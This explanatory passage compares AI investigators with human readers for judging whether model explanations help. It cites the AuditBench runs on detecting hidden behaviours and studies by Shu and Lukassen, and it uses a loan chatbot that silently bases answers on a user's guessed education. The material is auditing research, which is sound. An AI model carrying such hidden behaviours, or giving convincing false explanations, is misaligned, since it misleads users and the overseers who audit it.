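AI investigators allow experiments that would be impractical with people. AuditBench needed 896 runs for each tool, and every run had to start with no memory of the others. A person who has found a hidden behaviour can't give a second tool a fair test on it, because they already know what it is. If an AI investigator succeeds, the tool's output contains information that at least one reader can use.

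An explanation that helps a language model doesn't necessarily help people. Shu and colleagues asked a model to act as a human reader and judge whether posts were AI-written, using the original hints. It was right 76.4% of the time, while people did little better than chance. The researchers suggest that the model could already recognise AI writing, so it could succeed even with hints that were useless to people. That would explain why training hints on simulated decisions worked less well than training them on real ones.

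When an explanation fails to help an AI investigator, the result is equally hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8 may gain nothing from being told that a chatbot has guessed the user's education, because it can infer this from the remark about leaving school. Someone who has never thought about how chatbots respond to personal details could learn a lot from the same sentence. In other tasks people may do worse than the AI, for example because they are tired, in a hurry or impressed by fluent writing. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that explanations would mislead people even more than they misled the AI readers, but didn't test this.

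Training a stand-in on human decisions helps somewhat. Shu and colleagues trained a predictor on such decisions, then tested whether it could pick which of two explanations for the same post had led more people to the right answer. It picked correctly 64.1% of the time, or 72.4% when people's accuracy with the two explanations differed by at least 25 points. That was accurate enough for training better hints, but not for a developer to rely on when choosing between two similar explanations.

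For the loan chatbot, a researcher could use AI agents to test dozens of explanations and discard those that contain errors or leave out the assumption about education. The researcher would then test the remaining few with people, comparing each explanation with ordinary use of the chatbot and with a convincing false explanation. The researcher should also give these remaining explanations to the AI agents and check whether the same ones help both agents and people. If not, the earlier round may have discarded explanations that would have helped people.
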